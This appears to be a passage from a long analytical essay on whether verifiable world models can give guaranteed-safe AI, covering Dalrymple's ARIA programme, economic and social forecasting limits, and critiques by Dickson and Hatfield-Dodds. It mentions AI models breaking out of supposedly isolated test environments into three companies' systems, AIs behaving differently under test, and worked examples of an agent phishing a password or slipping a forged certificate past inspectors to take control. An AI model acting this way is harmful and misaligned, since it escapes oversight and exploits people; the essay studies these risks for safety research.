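But the standard is not very high. Jaraiz puts the average error of one-year-ahead growth forecasts for advanced economies at about 1.3 percentage points for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), about 1.5 for the OECD and about 1.0 for the average of many professional forecasters. If the IMF predicts growth of 1.5%, an error of average size would put the true figure at 0.2% or 2.8%. Some quantities are harder to predict than growth. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tested a newer agent-based model on Austria between 2015 and 2018. The model predicted consumption well, but neither it nor the older model it was compared with predicted investment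 well.

Jaraiz wanted to know how small such a model could be. His has about 2,000 simulated workers, who organise themselves into roughly 340 firms, and it runs on a desktop computer. Its main input is a single table of what each of 64 industries buys from the others. Over nine years of Austrian data, its growth forecasts were off by an average of 1.22 points. In the five years he counts as free of crisis, the average error was 0.42 points, slightly lower than the 0.48 he quotes for WIFO, an Austrian research institute. The model did much worse on two larger economies, overestimating growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.76 in France.

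These results come from a single researcher's draft, and the figure of 0.42 calls for some caution because it leaves out the crisis years. Jaraiz already knew which years those were, but a hospital has to order supplies without knowing whether a crisis is coming. He acknowledges that the model could not have predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. When he added the pandemic as a shock, the simulated economy shrank by 4.62% in the first year, while the real economy shrank by 6.6%. Pandemic years matter most for hospital purchasing, because every hospital needs the same masks and ventilators at once.

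The purchasing agent also deals with much finer detail than national output. The tables Jaraiz uses treat accommodation and food services as a single industry, and no one can work out from data that coarse what one drug from one factory will cost next March. Whether the factory's quality control will slip depends on a few managers and inspectors, and no economic model of this kind includes them.

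### How predictable people are

The Fragile Families Challenge was an unusually large test of how predictable individual lives are. It used data from a study of thousands of American families who had a child around 2000. Teams received information from the child's birth to age 9 and predicted six outcomes at age 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams took part and that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

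Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues looked more closely at one of the six outcomes, school grades, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and could train their algorithms on 2,121 children whose grades they knew. The best algorithm scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The scale uses squared errors, so a typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average every time (the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9).

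To find out why, they interviewed 40 of the families, and they divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error arises because children with identical survey answers later get different grades. One boy, called Charles in the study, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. During the measured term, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. No survey at age 9 could have recorded these events, so no algorithm using only that survey could have taken them into account.

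Learning error arises because the algorithm has too few examples to work out the average grade for each combination of answers. If each of the 12,942 answers were a yes or no, there would be about 10³⁸⁹⁶ combinations, which Lundberg and colleagues note is far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A longer survey would reduce irreducible error by leaving less out, but it would also make learning harder. Machine learning has improved a great deal since the Challenge, and today's methods might well score higher, but they could reduce only the learning error unless the data or the time horizon also changed.

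Predicting school grades six years ahead may be a poor guide to predicting whether a nurse will read a label tonight. The hospital also needs many of its predictions only for large groups, which are much easier to predict than individuals. If 10,000 patients each have an independent 10% chance of needing a certain drug this month, the expected number is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30, and the hospital can be fairly sure that 1,100 doses will be enough. The calculation fails when the patients stop being independent. An epidemic that raises everyone's chance to 20% brings the expected number to 2,000, which is 33 standard deviations above the old average. Averages are also not much help with some harms that depend on what one person does, such as the nurse with the tape.

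### The gap in variables and in time

The largest nonlinear system in the verification benchmarks, the power grid, has 42 variables and a five-second horizon. The table compares the models above with these figures.

| Model | Size | Size ÷ 42 | Time covered | Time ÷ 5 seconds | Match with reality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth system | 7.9 × 10¹¹ variables | 19 billion | 3 hours (13 months planned) | 2,160 (about 7 million) | No figure; a test of speed | Klocke and colleagues |
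| Minimal cell, 2022 | 7,000 processes | 170 | 20 minutes | 240 | No single figure | Salian |
| Minimal cell, 2026 | Thousands of molecules | At least 50 | 105 minutes | 1,260 | Cycle within 2 minutes on average | Yates |
| Austrian economy, small version | About 2,000 workers | About 50 | 1 year | 6.3 million | Growth wrong by 1.22 points on average | Jaraiz |
| School grades | 12,942 pieces of information | 310 | 6 years | 38 million | Typical error 10% below that of the average | Lundberg and colleagues |

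The purchasing agent's horizon is a year, or 31.5 million seconds. That is 6.3 million times longer than the period covered by the power grid proof, or nearly seven orders of magnitude. The Earth simulation has ten orders of magnitude more variables than the grid model. The model of Austria, with 8.8 million agents, has at least five orders of magnitude more, counting just one variable per agent. The hospitals' 200,000 stock levels alone outnumber the grid model's variables by nearly 5,000 to one.

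Difficulty doesn't grow in proportion to the gaps in size and time, so multiplying them to get 10¹⁷ doesn't measure how much harder the problem is. Both gaps also depend heavily on the choice of units and records. For example, the neural network that flies the verified quadrotor updates the controls ten times a second, so the proof for five seconds of flight covers 50 decisions. An agent that places orders once a day makes 365 decisions in a year, only about seven times as many. If it acts once a minute, it makes 525,600, or about 10,000 times as many. Where someone has found an invariant, as in the proof about cars following one another, there is no gap in time horizon.

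The gap in size depends just as much on which models are compared. Bak and colleagues verified linear systems with up to a billion variables, and the Earth simulation has only about 790 times that many. This ratio greatly understates the gap because the atmosphere and ocean are nonlinear, so a count of variables means little without considering the equations.

### What the counts leave out

Builders of a simulator choose the variables they need for their own question. About two fifths of the variables in the Earth simulation describe 19 chemical and biological quantities in each cell of the ocean. Climate scientists need these quantities to track carbon, but a hospital buying gloves does not need them. Jaraiz's economic model has less than 1/4,000 as many agents as the one by Poledna and colleagues, yet in ordinary years its forecasts for Austria are about as accurate as those of professional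 institutions. Estimates based on simulators could therefore greatly overstate the size of the model that a guarantee needs.

A good forecast is easier to achieve than a guarantee, however. Jaraiz runs his model twelve times for each year with different random numbers, discards any run in which the simulated economy collapses into runaway inflation or mass bankruptcy, and averages the rest. Discarding those runs probably improves the forecast, and it is sensible if the collapses are only a side effect of simulating a country with 2,000 workers. But anyone proving safety would first have to show that the real economy cannot collapse in the same way. For a hospital that depends on its suppliers, the model has to allow for mass bankruptcy.

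The count also treats all variables as equal, whether or not anyone knows the laws that govern them. A model with three variables like a nurse's trust in the agent's choices could be harder to justify than one with a billion atmospheric temperatures. Physicists have equations for temperature and instruments to measure it, but nobody has an equation for a nurse's trust that holds from one ward to the next, and a questionnaire would give at best a rough value.

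Data about the starting state are just as uneven. Klocke and colleagues started their simulated atmosphere from a reconstruction of the real weather on 1 January 2020, which meteorologists assemble from observations around the world. No comparable record exists of what suppliers have in their warehouses, which of them depend on the same factory, or how the staff of twenty hospitals work around a shortage. Companies keep some of this information secret, and some of it exists only in people's habits.

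Finally, the count leaves out any connection that nobody knows about. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), AI models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated but had internet access. A world model that left out the internet connection would have been smaller and easier to verify. It could also have supported a valid proof that the tests would not affect any outside computer, even though they did.

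## The case that the gap can be closed

The people who want to build these world models know how large the world is, but they think a guarantee requires modeling much less of it than a full simulation would. They also think AI can write most of the model.

Dalrymple first described the plan under his online name, davidad, in a December 2022 post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", roughly the time during which misuse of advanced AI, or a mistake with it, could cause a global catastrophe, without causing a catastrophe itself. His architecture separates three jobs: learning a model of how the world works and what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. As a precedent he cites MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model of the game it is playing. He thought it could probably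 still beat the language model GPT-4 at Go. The architecture's name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argues against merging the planning, management and auditing of a large task, such as building a factory, into a single opaque process.

Dalrymple's plan depends on four hypotheses. One, which he calls Scientific Sufficiency, is that people can train a world model that predicts enough of the world to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can understand it as fully as they understand existing science. The other three are that a readable list of conditions can capture safety from extinction-level disasters, that software can check an AI system against the model and the list, and that training can produce systems that work to a time limit. If any of the four is false, he expects this to become clear before deployment, so the project would fail without doing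 damage. That seems right for a model that predicts badly, but a model that predicts well could still omit a rare route to harm, and the data might not reveal the omission until the harm occurred.

In a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie compare the world model to a cross between Google Earth and two video games. It would cover every scale from quantum chemistry upwards, but in fine detail only where that matters. For example, a robot doing a chemistry experiment needs a model of the reactions, because they might cause an explosion, but a robot tidying the same room doesn't. Kolly and Segerie call building the world model one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, and report that Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They also say that nobody knows how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to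 include.

Dalrymple now considers the post largely outdated. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) presents a more modest version as the thesis of a research programme at ARIA, a UK government funding agency. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), gives the budget as £59 million. Under the 2024 thesis, AI systems would help experts model only the "task-relevant aspects" of the world, and people would audit every change to the model. A "gatekeeper" would allow an AI system to run only if the chance of an unsafe outcome stayed below an agreed limit for every starting condition in a set of plausible ones. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. The programme has since changed course, as Ammann explains in a second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*.

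### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A chatbot whose developer has tested it but has no model of its effects |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will see next |
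| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against models of their own | A system that proposes many models of an epidemic and must give the published ones reasonable weight |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, which experts have audited in full | A model of hospital supplies that an AI drafts as a program and specialists check line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A model of a motor that provably allows for everything the physics allows |
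| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A translated program that gives the same output as the original for every input |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, level 0 because nobody has stated any assumptions about the world and level 5 because the specification doesn't need any. Very few useful requirements can do without such assumptions. Even the translated program depends on the assumption that the computer runs it correctly.

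Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to fundamental physics, but the proof about the braking car assumes a maximum deceleration that an engineer would have to measure. Level 3 fits the car better. They argue that today's physics is already accurate enough for level 4, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to current AI systems, but they expect the immense amount of computation to be one of the main obstacles.

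A single system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for sensors and a weaker level for social phenomena. They doubt that anyone could build a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour, because such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They would therefore leave human behaviour nondeterministic.

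In the hospital network, the stock arithmetic could be exact, the pumps could have an audited model, and the nurses could be represented by a list of possible actions. Modeling the parts in different ways saves a lot of work, but it doesn't strengthen a guarantee that depends on all of them. A proof about doses is only as reliable as the list of what nurses might do, so someone has to have checked that list.

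### From translated code to a stable climate

The eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch vary widely in how much of the world they need to model. The smallest is probably translating a program from one language to another, such as from C to Rust. The new program must do the same as the old one and must not contain certain kinds of security flaw. Its world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Screening orders for synthetic DNA needs a larger model, which covers how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI that diagnoses patients needs a model of the human body and of environmental causes of illness.

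The most ambitious proposal is a "climate agent", which would design geoengineering schemes and prove that they stabilise the climate without damaging the ecosystem. The proof would have to cover every plausible history of the climate, whereas the Earth simulation covers one at a time, and somebody would first have to define a healthy ecosystem mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that verified sensors and remote kill switches, for example, may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not.

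The ARIA thesis is more selective about where to begin. Dalrymple wants early applications to be "known in principle", meaning that the main difficulty is not a lack of scientific consensus or detailed measurements. They should also be "predictable in principle", which excludes systems where tiny initial differences come to dominate the outcome. He accepts problems that are hard because they have many components. His list of candidates includes supply chains and inventory, and by his criteria the hospitals' 200,000 stock levels would be a good place to start, but a nurse's trust in the purchasing agent would not. The list also includes weather prediction, the textbook case of sensitivity to small differences, so he may have meant the criteria loosely.

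Proponents hope to make the larger problems smaller in three ways. The first is abstraction, which replaces a detailed model with a smaller one that is still sound. The second is AI-assisted modelling, in which AI systems of roughly human ability would write most of the model and human experts would audit the result. The third is to use coarse bounds, which are crude limits on harm, instead of a full account of human values. In an example Kolly and Segerie take from Dalrymple, keeping the volume below 80 decibels protects people's hearing without any understanding of music.

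None of this would help if the world were too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies, which differ a lot in strength.

### Putting the uncertainty inside the model

A world model can include uncertainty about itself. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the verifier will take this uncertainty into account, as in their calculation with an error rate per step, so an unreliable model will produce a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This answers the crudest form of the objection, since the purchasing agent's model needn't predict the day a storm will close a port, as long as it allows for a closure on any day.

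A set of probability distributions can express less obvious doubts, such as whether two failures are independent. Suppose two suppliers make the same drug, and each fails to deliver in a given month with a probability between 1% and 10%. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is between 0.01% and 1%. If they might both depend on the same factory, it could be as high as 10%. With a safety limit of 2%, the verifier would accept a plan that relies on these suppliers if their failures were known to be independent, but would reject it if they might share a factory. Rejection is correct in that case, given what the modellers know. But if nobody had thought of a shared factory, the modellers would probably have assumed independence, and the verifier would have certified a risk of at most 1%.

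So the guarantee accounts only for the uncertainties that someone thought to include. Kolly and Segerie say the method helps with known unknowns that are hard to assign probabilities to, but concede that it doesn't solve the problem of unknown unknowns.

The modellers could widen the set until it covered almost anything, but then useful plans would fail too. According to a commenter on davidad's post, for any trick a hostile AI might try, at least one model in the set must expose it, yet some reasonable plans must pass in every model. The commenter thought this step concealed much of the work, and that a toy example ought to exist if the idea was sound. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed and already meant to produce one. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation of any size that handled uncertainty in this way.

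### The assumptions behind every other strategy

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every strategy for safe AI, including testing, relies on beliefs about the world, any of which might be wrong. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without trouble, its developer may infer that it will rarely fail. That inference depends on road conditions staying the same, but human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

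A written model at least lets other people find its assumptions. For example, AI models broke into three organisations' systems during cyber tests. If a written model had stated beforehand that the test environment had no internet access, an auditor could have checked that claim, and software could have kept checking it during the tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other means. This may be true of *ensuring*, but strategies differ in how many assumptions they depend on and how easily people can check them. Suppose the hospitals let the agent only draft orders, and a pharmacist approves each one. This assumes that the pharmacist notices bad orders, which may well be false when the pharmacist is busy. But the hospitals can measure how often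 the pharmacist misses them by inserting some bad orders as a test, and the arrangement reduces the risk without anyone having to model the suppliers' finances. The complexity of the world is a bigger problem for strategies that depend on describing it than for those that mostly don't. Dalrymple and colleagues might not object to this, since they recommend using guaranteed-safe AI alongside less demanding methods.

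### What a dangerous AI would have to know

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many of the worst scenarios for loss of control involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. They infer that if AI systems can become powerful enough to do this, then people can create sufficiently accurate world models. On this view, someone who thinks society is too unpredictable to model should also doubt that an AI could gain control of it by planning.

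The argument covers only harm that depends on good planning. A safety specification for the hospitals also has to cover accidents, such as a nurse taping the wrong tubing to an old pump. If an agent causes such an accident, the agent's own model was poor. Even for deliberate harm, it isn't obvious that the agent needs an accurate model to succeed.

An agent can often succeed by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, as long as it can recognise success and survive its failures. Suppose an AI agent asks ten employees for a password, and each has an independent 20% chance of giving it away. The agent has an 89% chance of getting the password (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though it can't predict what any of the ten will do.

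Surviving the failures might be difficult, however. If each refusal brings a 50% chance that someone raises the alarm and shuts the agent down, its overall chance of success is at most 33%, no matter how many people it asks. To reach 90%, it would have to choose people who each comply 82% of the time, which would require knowing them rather well. The inference that a dangerous agent must have accurate models is therefore much more convincing for plans that a single visible failure would ruin. An attempt to take power from humans who are watching for it may well be such a plan. The inference is weaker for slower kinds of harm that allow many retries.

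Feedback can also help the verifier. The braking car's safety controller, for instance, doesn't need to predict the next request, because it keeps checking the car's position. In its call for proposals, ARIA similarly asks for guarantees over a limited horizon and a backup policy that takes over when verification fails. The obvious backup for a car is to stop, but a hospital can't stop buying drugs, so its backup would need its own safety argument.

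An agent looking for one way through can also succeed with much less knowledge than a verifier needs to rule out every way. The agent can get a forged safety certificate past the hospitals if it knows of one inspector who doesn't check, while the verifier has to be right about every inspector to prove that no forgery gets through. A world model that describes 990 of 1,000 inspectors correctly still contains ten mistakes that an agent could search for and exploit.

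Proponents have a good answer to part of this. The verifier checks one particular AI system, so it needn't consider every conceivable plan, and it can reject any action whose effects it can't predict. Kolly and Segerie give the example of experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The world model doesn't need a complete theory of physics, because the verifier would block an AI system that might interfere with the experiments. In the same way, the purchasing agent could be confined to products that every ward already uses, though this would rule out the cheaper tubing and lose the hospitals some savings. The model must still identify which actions have effects it can't predict, which is hard when an order for tubing looks like every other order.

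Even if a dangerous AI had an accurate and fairly complete model of the world, that model might be buried in billions of numerical weights that nobody can interpret, which would put it at level 1. The ARIA thesis requires human teams to audit the model, because every guarantee depends on it. Dalrymple acknowledged in his 2022 post that MuZero's training does nothing to make its model readable, and that this makes Scientific Sufficiency more speculative. He still thought it much more plausible than extracting what an AI knows from a network that learned everything in one piece. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that reading and editing an advanced AI's world model would be enough to align it with human values, but it begins with a hypothetical in which the tools for doing so exist.

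The verifier also needs its model before a dangerous AI exists, so an accurate model inside that AI would come too late. The plan is to have less capable systems help write the verifier's model, but Kolly and Segerie object that these systems would have to be very close to AGI, which would leave little time before more dangerous systems arrive.

### The rules of chess

The verifier doesn't have to use the agent's model, however. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Nora Ammann explains that the world model is conceptually separate from the AI system under test. People could write the world model themselves, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason this might be easier than understanding the agent: the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing it well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are far easier to write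 down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. A world model could similarly be small and readable even if the AI that acts in the world is large and hard to understand.

The chess example is apt because the rules allow every legal move without predicting which one the opponent will make, just as the nondeterministic model of a nurse allows every action on a list. The list for chess is certain to be complete because people invented the game and wrote down all its rules, but nobody wrote the rules for what nurses do with tubing. Even a complete and simple model can be very hard to use in a proof. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and nobody has proved whether the player who moves first can force a win.

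In some domains the world is more complex than the policy. For example, a policy of reordering any product when stocks fall below two weeks' supply fits in one sentence that anyone can understand, but whether it is safe depends on patients, factories, staff and rival buyers. Dalrymple and colleagues regard which is simpler as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each domain.

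## The case that the gap cannot be closed

Sceptics think that in the domains where AI could do the most harm, the world is plainly more complex than verified cyber-physical models. Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk, both value formal verification for finding software errors but doubt that it can give strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. Their reasons are fairly independent, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

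### The Moon and the missile warning

The oldest objection is that a proof connects one piece of mathematics to another, and somebody still has to connect the mathematics to the world. Smith (1985) raised it in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. His example was an American missile warning system that mistook the rising Moon for a massive attack in 1960 (recounted in Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*), and he asked what it would have meant to prove that system correct.

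Suppose the specification required an alarm whenever the radar received strong echoes from above the horizon (an invented detail). The designers had forgotten that the Moon also returns echoes, so a program proven to meet this specification would still have raised the false alarm.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988) that a proof can apply to an abstract algorithm, but only observation can show how a program will behave on a physical machine, because the running program is a chain of causes and effects. Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that this refutes only the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. He accepts that all models simplify, and adds that verification is expensive, so engineers sometimes just assume that the less critical functions work.

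Paulson's reply is convincing for a car, because tests can cover what the proof leaves out. It is less convincing for guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs partly because they think tests are inadequate for an AI system that might behave differently when it detects a test. Tests of the world model are more reliable than tests of the AI, since a brake works the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. But the world model also has to describe people, such as suppliers, who may well behave differently during an inspection.

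Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, repeated Smith's point in a 2020 column. In passages quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models", and that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right about the accidents, a proof that software meets its requirements would have prevented very few of them.

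### What the proof about the Mars lander left out

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the system that helped the rover navigate to the ground. The tool explored every state the design could reach, so it could rule out internal errors for all permitted inputs. The verification did not cover the landing or a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

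Dickson cites a historical failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions and an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%. The figures are rough, and the record includes missions from the early decades of spaceflight. But whatever software's true share is, improving it cannot remove the risk from other causes.

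He also argues that if it were practical to prove that a drone cannot crash, somebody would probably be selling such proofs, because they would be worth a great deal of money. He uses self-driving cars as his test case. Lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily in them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

One reply posted with the essay offers ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, as a counterexample. Another points out that the proof assumes the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. ACAS X does show that people can prove useful theorems about moving vehicles, but the theorems leave out roughly what Dickson would expect them to. The argument from absence is still weaker than it looks, because companies may have skipped such proofs over their cost, which could fall.

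Dickson expects that we can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, objects in the comments on the essay that engineers use approximate models to build bridges that last for centuries. Another commenter answers that the rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably design one that met every rule and still collapsed.

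This seems to me the best point in the exchange.

A safety margin protects a bridge against chance errors, but an AI system that searched for flaws in its world model would look for the conditions the margin doesn't cover.

### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a tool with around a million users that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the code and reality. Each step between levels can introduce a mistake. He argues that using a world model and a verifier only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

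Moving a problem can still be progress if the new problem is easier. The proof about the braking car replaced the question of whether a neural network drives safely with whether the car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared, which an engineer can test on a track. In the hospital network, the question of whether an order for tubing is safe becomes whether a list contains everything a nurse might do with the tubing, which looks at least as hard to answer. The objection is therefore strongest where the model has to describe people.

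Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI models are too large to verify. Even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than any controller in the verification competition. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the work, but it would make the conclusions irrelevant. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶. This objection is easier to answer, since a verifier doesn't always have to look inside the network, as in the braking car example.

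### A machine that makes nothing harmful

The dispute about complexity is clearest for DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order. Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound.

Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people requires simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and the best whole-cell simulations cover one cell of a very simple bacterium. A sequence might also do harm in another way, such as by insertion into a person's DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

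According to one reply posted with the essay, Dickson is attacking a much more ambitious proposal than the real one. The reply quotes a passage about synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and nobody would have to simulate a cell.

The advocates' writing can be read as a call to block a list of sequences or to block everything harmful. Blocking a list requires a model of the machine and a rule for comparing sequences, while blocking everything harmful requires a model of human biology. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI system for biochemical design would refuse any design that wasn't provably safe for humans. Nobody knows how to prove that a design is safe for humans.

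However, the list would not include a new virus, which is what terrorists use AI to design in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario. The proof in the reply therefore looks achievable but doesn't cover the attack that motivated it. Omohundro suggests that the machine could instead accept only sequences with a regulator's digital signature. This would stop the new virus as long as the regulator recognised the danger, but the proof would not cover that judgement.

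The same difficulty arises in software too. Another commenter asks how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's database server. Each request might look harmless, and the proof would need an exact description of every server the program could reach, including its flaws. Programmers can prove a great deal about what their own program does, but to prove that it does no damage elsewhere, they would also have to model everything it could affect.

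### Measurements that nobody has

Even a perfect model needs a starting state. Dickson gives the example of a fragment of human brain that scientists at Google finished mapping in 2024. The fragment measures about one cubic millimetre, a millionth of a brain, and contains roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The data take up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same detail would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. One of the scientists thought a map of the whole brain was unlikely within the next few decades.

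Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even with a perfect model of physics, people would have to infer missing facts from data and allow cautiously for uncertainty. Dickson complains that they offer no solution, although collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

But verification doesn't usually need an exact starting state. A medical proof could cover a set of possible patients, just as the proof about the car covers a range of positions and speeds. If the set includes people with a penicillin allergy, nobody can prove that penicillin is safe for all of them, but an allergy test narrows the set without a map of anyone's brain. It is harder to know which facts about a patient matter. Doctors know this for penicillin but may not for a new drug.

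### The machine on the bench

Dickson asks how, given a flawless proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Its circuits might differ from the design, the factory might have introduced a defect, or someone might have added a backdoor. To check, an inspector might have to take the machine apart and study its complete designs, and giving inspectors that access creates security risks. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the system at all, so a company could publish a proof about one system and run another.

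Dickson concludes that these guarantees would require intensive, continuous inspection, which he thinks AI companies are unlikely to accept. Airlines manage a similar problem by inspecting aircraft throughout their working lives. But the objection does weaken one promised benefit of guaranteed-safe AI, that parties who distrust each other could rely on a proof because any of them can check it with a computer. They would also need to check the machine itself, and a rival may refuse them access.

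### Not soon, or never

Dickson mostly confines his conclusions to the near term. He doubts that AI will help with the modelling soon enough, but he doesn't claim that biology or brain mapping will never advance. Showing that the gap can never be closed would take a different kind of argument, and some researchers have looked for one in the theory of computation.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. Their result depends on strict definitions:

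- A safe system never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- A trusted system is one that people assume to be safe.
- An AGI has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

An example shows how the proof works. Someone asks Ann, who never says anything false, "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" Answering either "yes" or "no" would make her answer false, so she has to stay silent. A bystander who trusts her can work this out and correctly say that her answer is not "no".

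Panigrahy and Sharan do the same with a program. In the simplest version, a safe system A judges whether programs always finish. The program G runs A on G itself. If A answers that G always finishes, G runs forever; otherwise G finishes at once. That answer would therefore be false, so A never gives it, and G always finishes. Anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always finishes, but A can never give that answer, so A is not an AGI. An improved version of A could judge G correctly, but the same method produces a new program that the improved version cannot.

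They also prove a time-limited version. For any limit T, there is a question with a short proof that A cannot answer in much less than T steps. In another version, A gives probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25. Some program then provably finishes with probability at least 99%, yet A always abstains on it.

These results do not prevent anyone from building a safe system. A fails only in that it gives no answer to a puzzle that refers to A, and a hospital can buy gloves from an agent that cannot solve such puzzles. Giving no answer is also acceptable for a verifier that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe. Panigrahy and Sharan describe the results as worst cases and say that looser definitions could still be useful in practice. They also speculate that general-purpose systems might encounter self-referential problems in ordinary use.

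### Every program, or one program

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint, considers a universal verifier, an algorithm that can decide whether any given program behaves safely. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out such an algorithm. For any program X, one can write a second program that runs X in isolation and does something unsafe if X ever finishes. The second program is unsafe exactly when X finishes, so a universal verifier could be used to determine whether X finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

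Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. On this argument, supervision by a second AI system doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of the job would have the same problem.

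But as Omohundro replies in the discussion of Dickson's essay, engineers only need to verify the program they intend to use, and they can design it so that a proof is manageable. The braking car, for example, has a proof even though reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable in general.

An earlier result of this kind, in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" by Alfonseca and colleagues, received wide press coverage. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, disputes popular summaries that interpreted the result as ruling out the design of complex AI systems without unintended consequences. If that reading were right, the result would count against formal verification as a whole.

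Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. The theorem about rewriting also need not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, but Gumbau Mezquita considers this restriction a sacrifice of generality.

The conclusion that a certified system must stop changing seems to go further than the theorem supports. Suppose the safety property is "always gives an answer", which is close to an example in the preprint. Suppose also that each rewrite swaps the outputs 0 and 1, and makes the program hang wherever it would have given any other output. This rewrite can make a safe program unsafe, so the theorem applies to it. But a program that always outputs 0 becomes one that always outputs 1, then changes back at the next rewrite. Its behaviour never stops changing, and it provably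 stays safe.

The preprint also proves that if a verifier observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approves whatever passes its checks, some system will behave perfectly on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. A verifier that analyses the program's rules can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as KeYmaera X did for the car.

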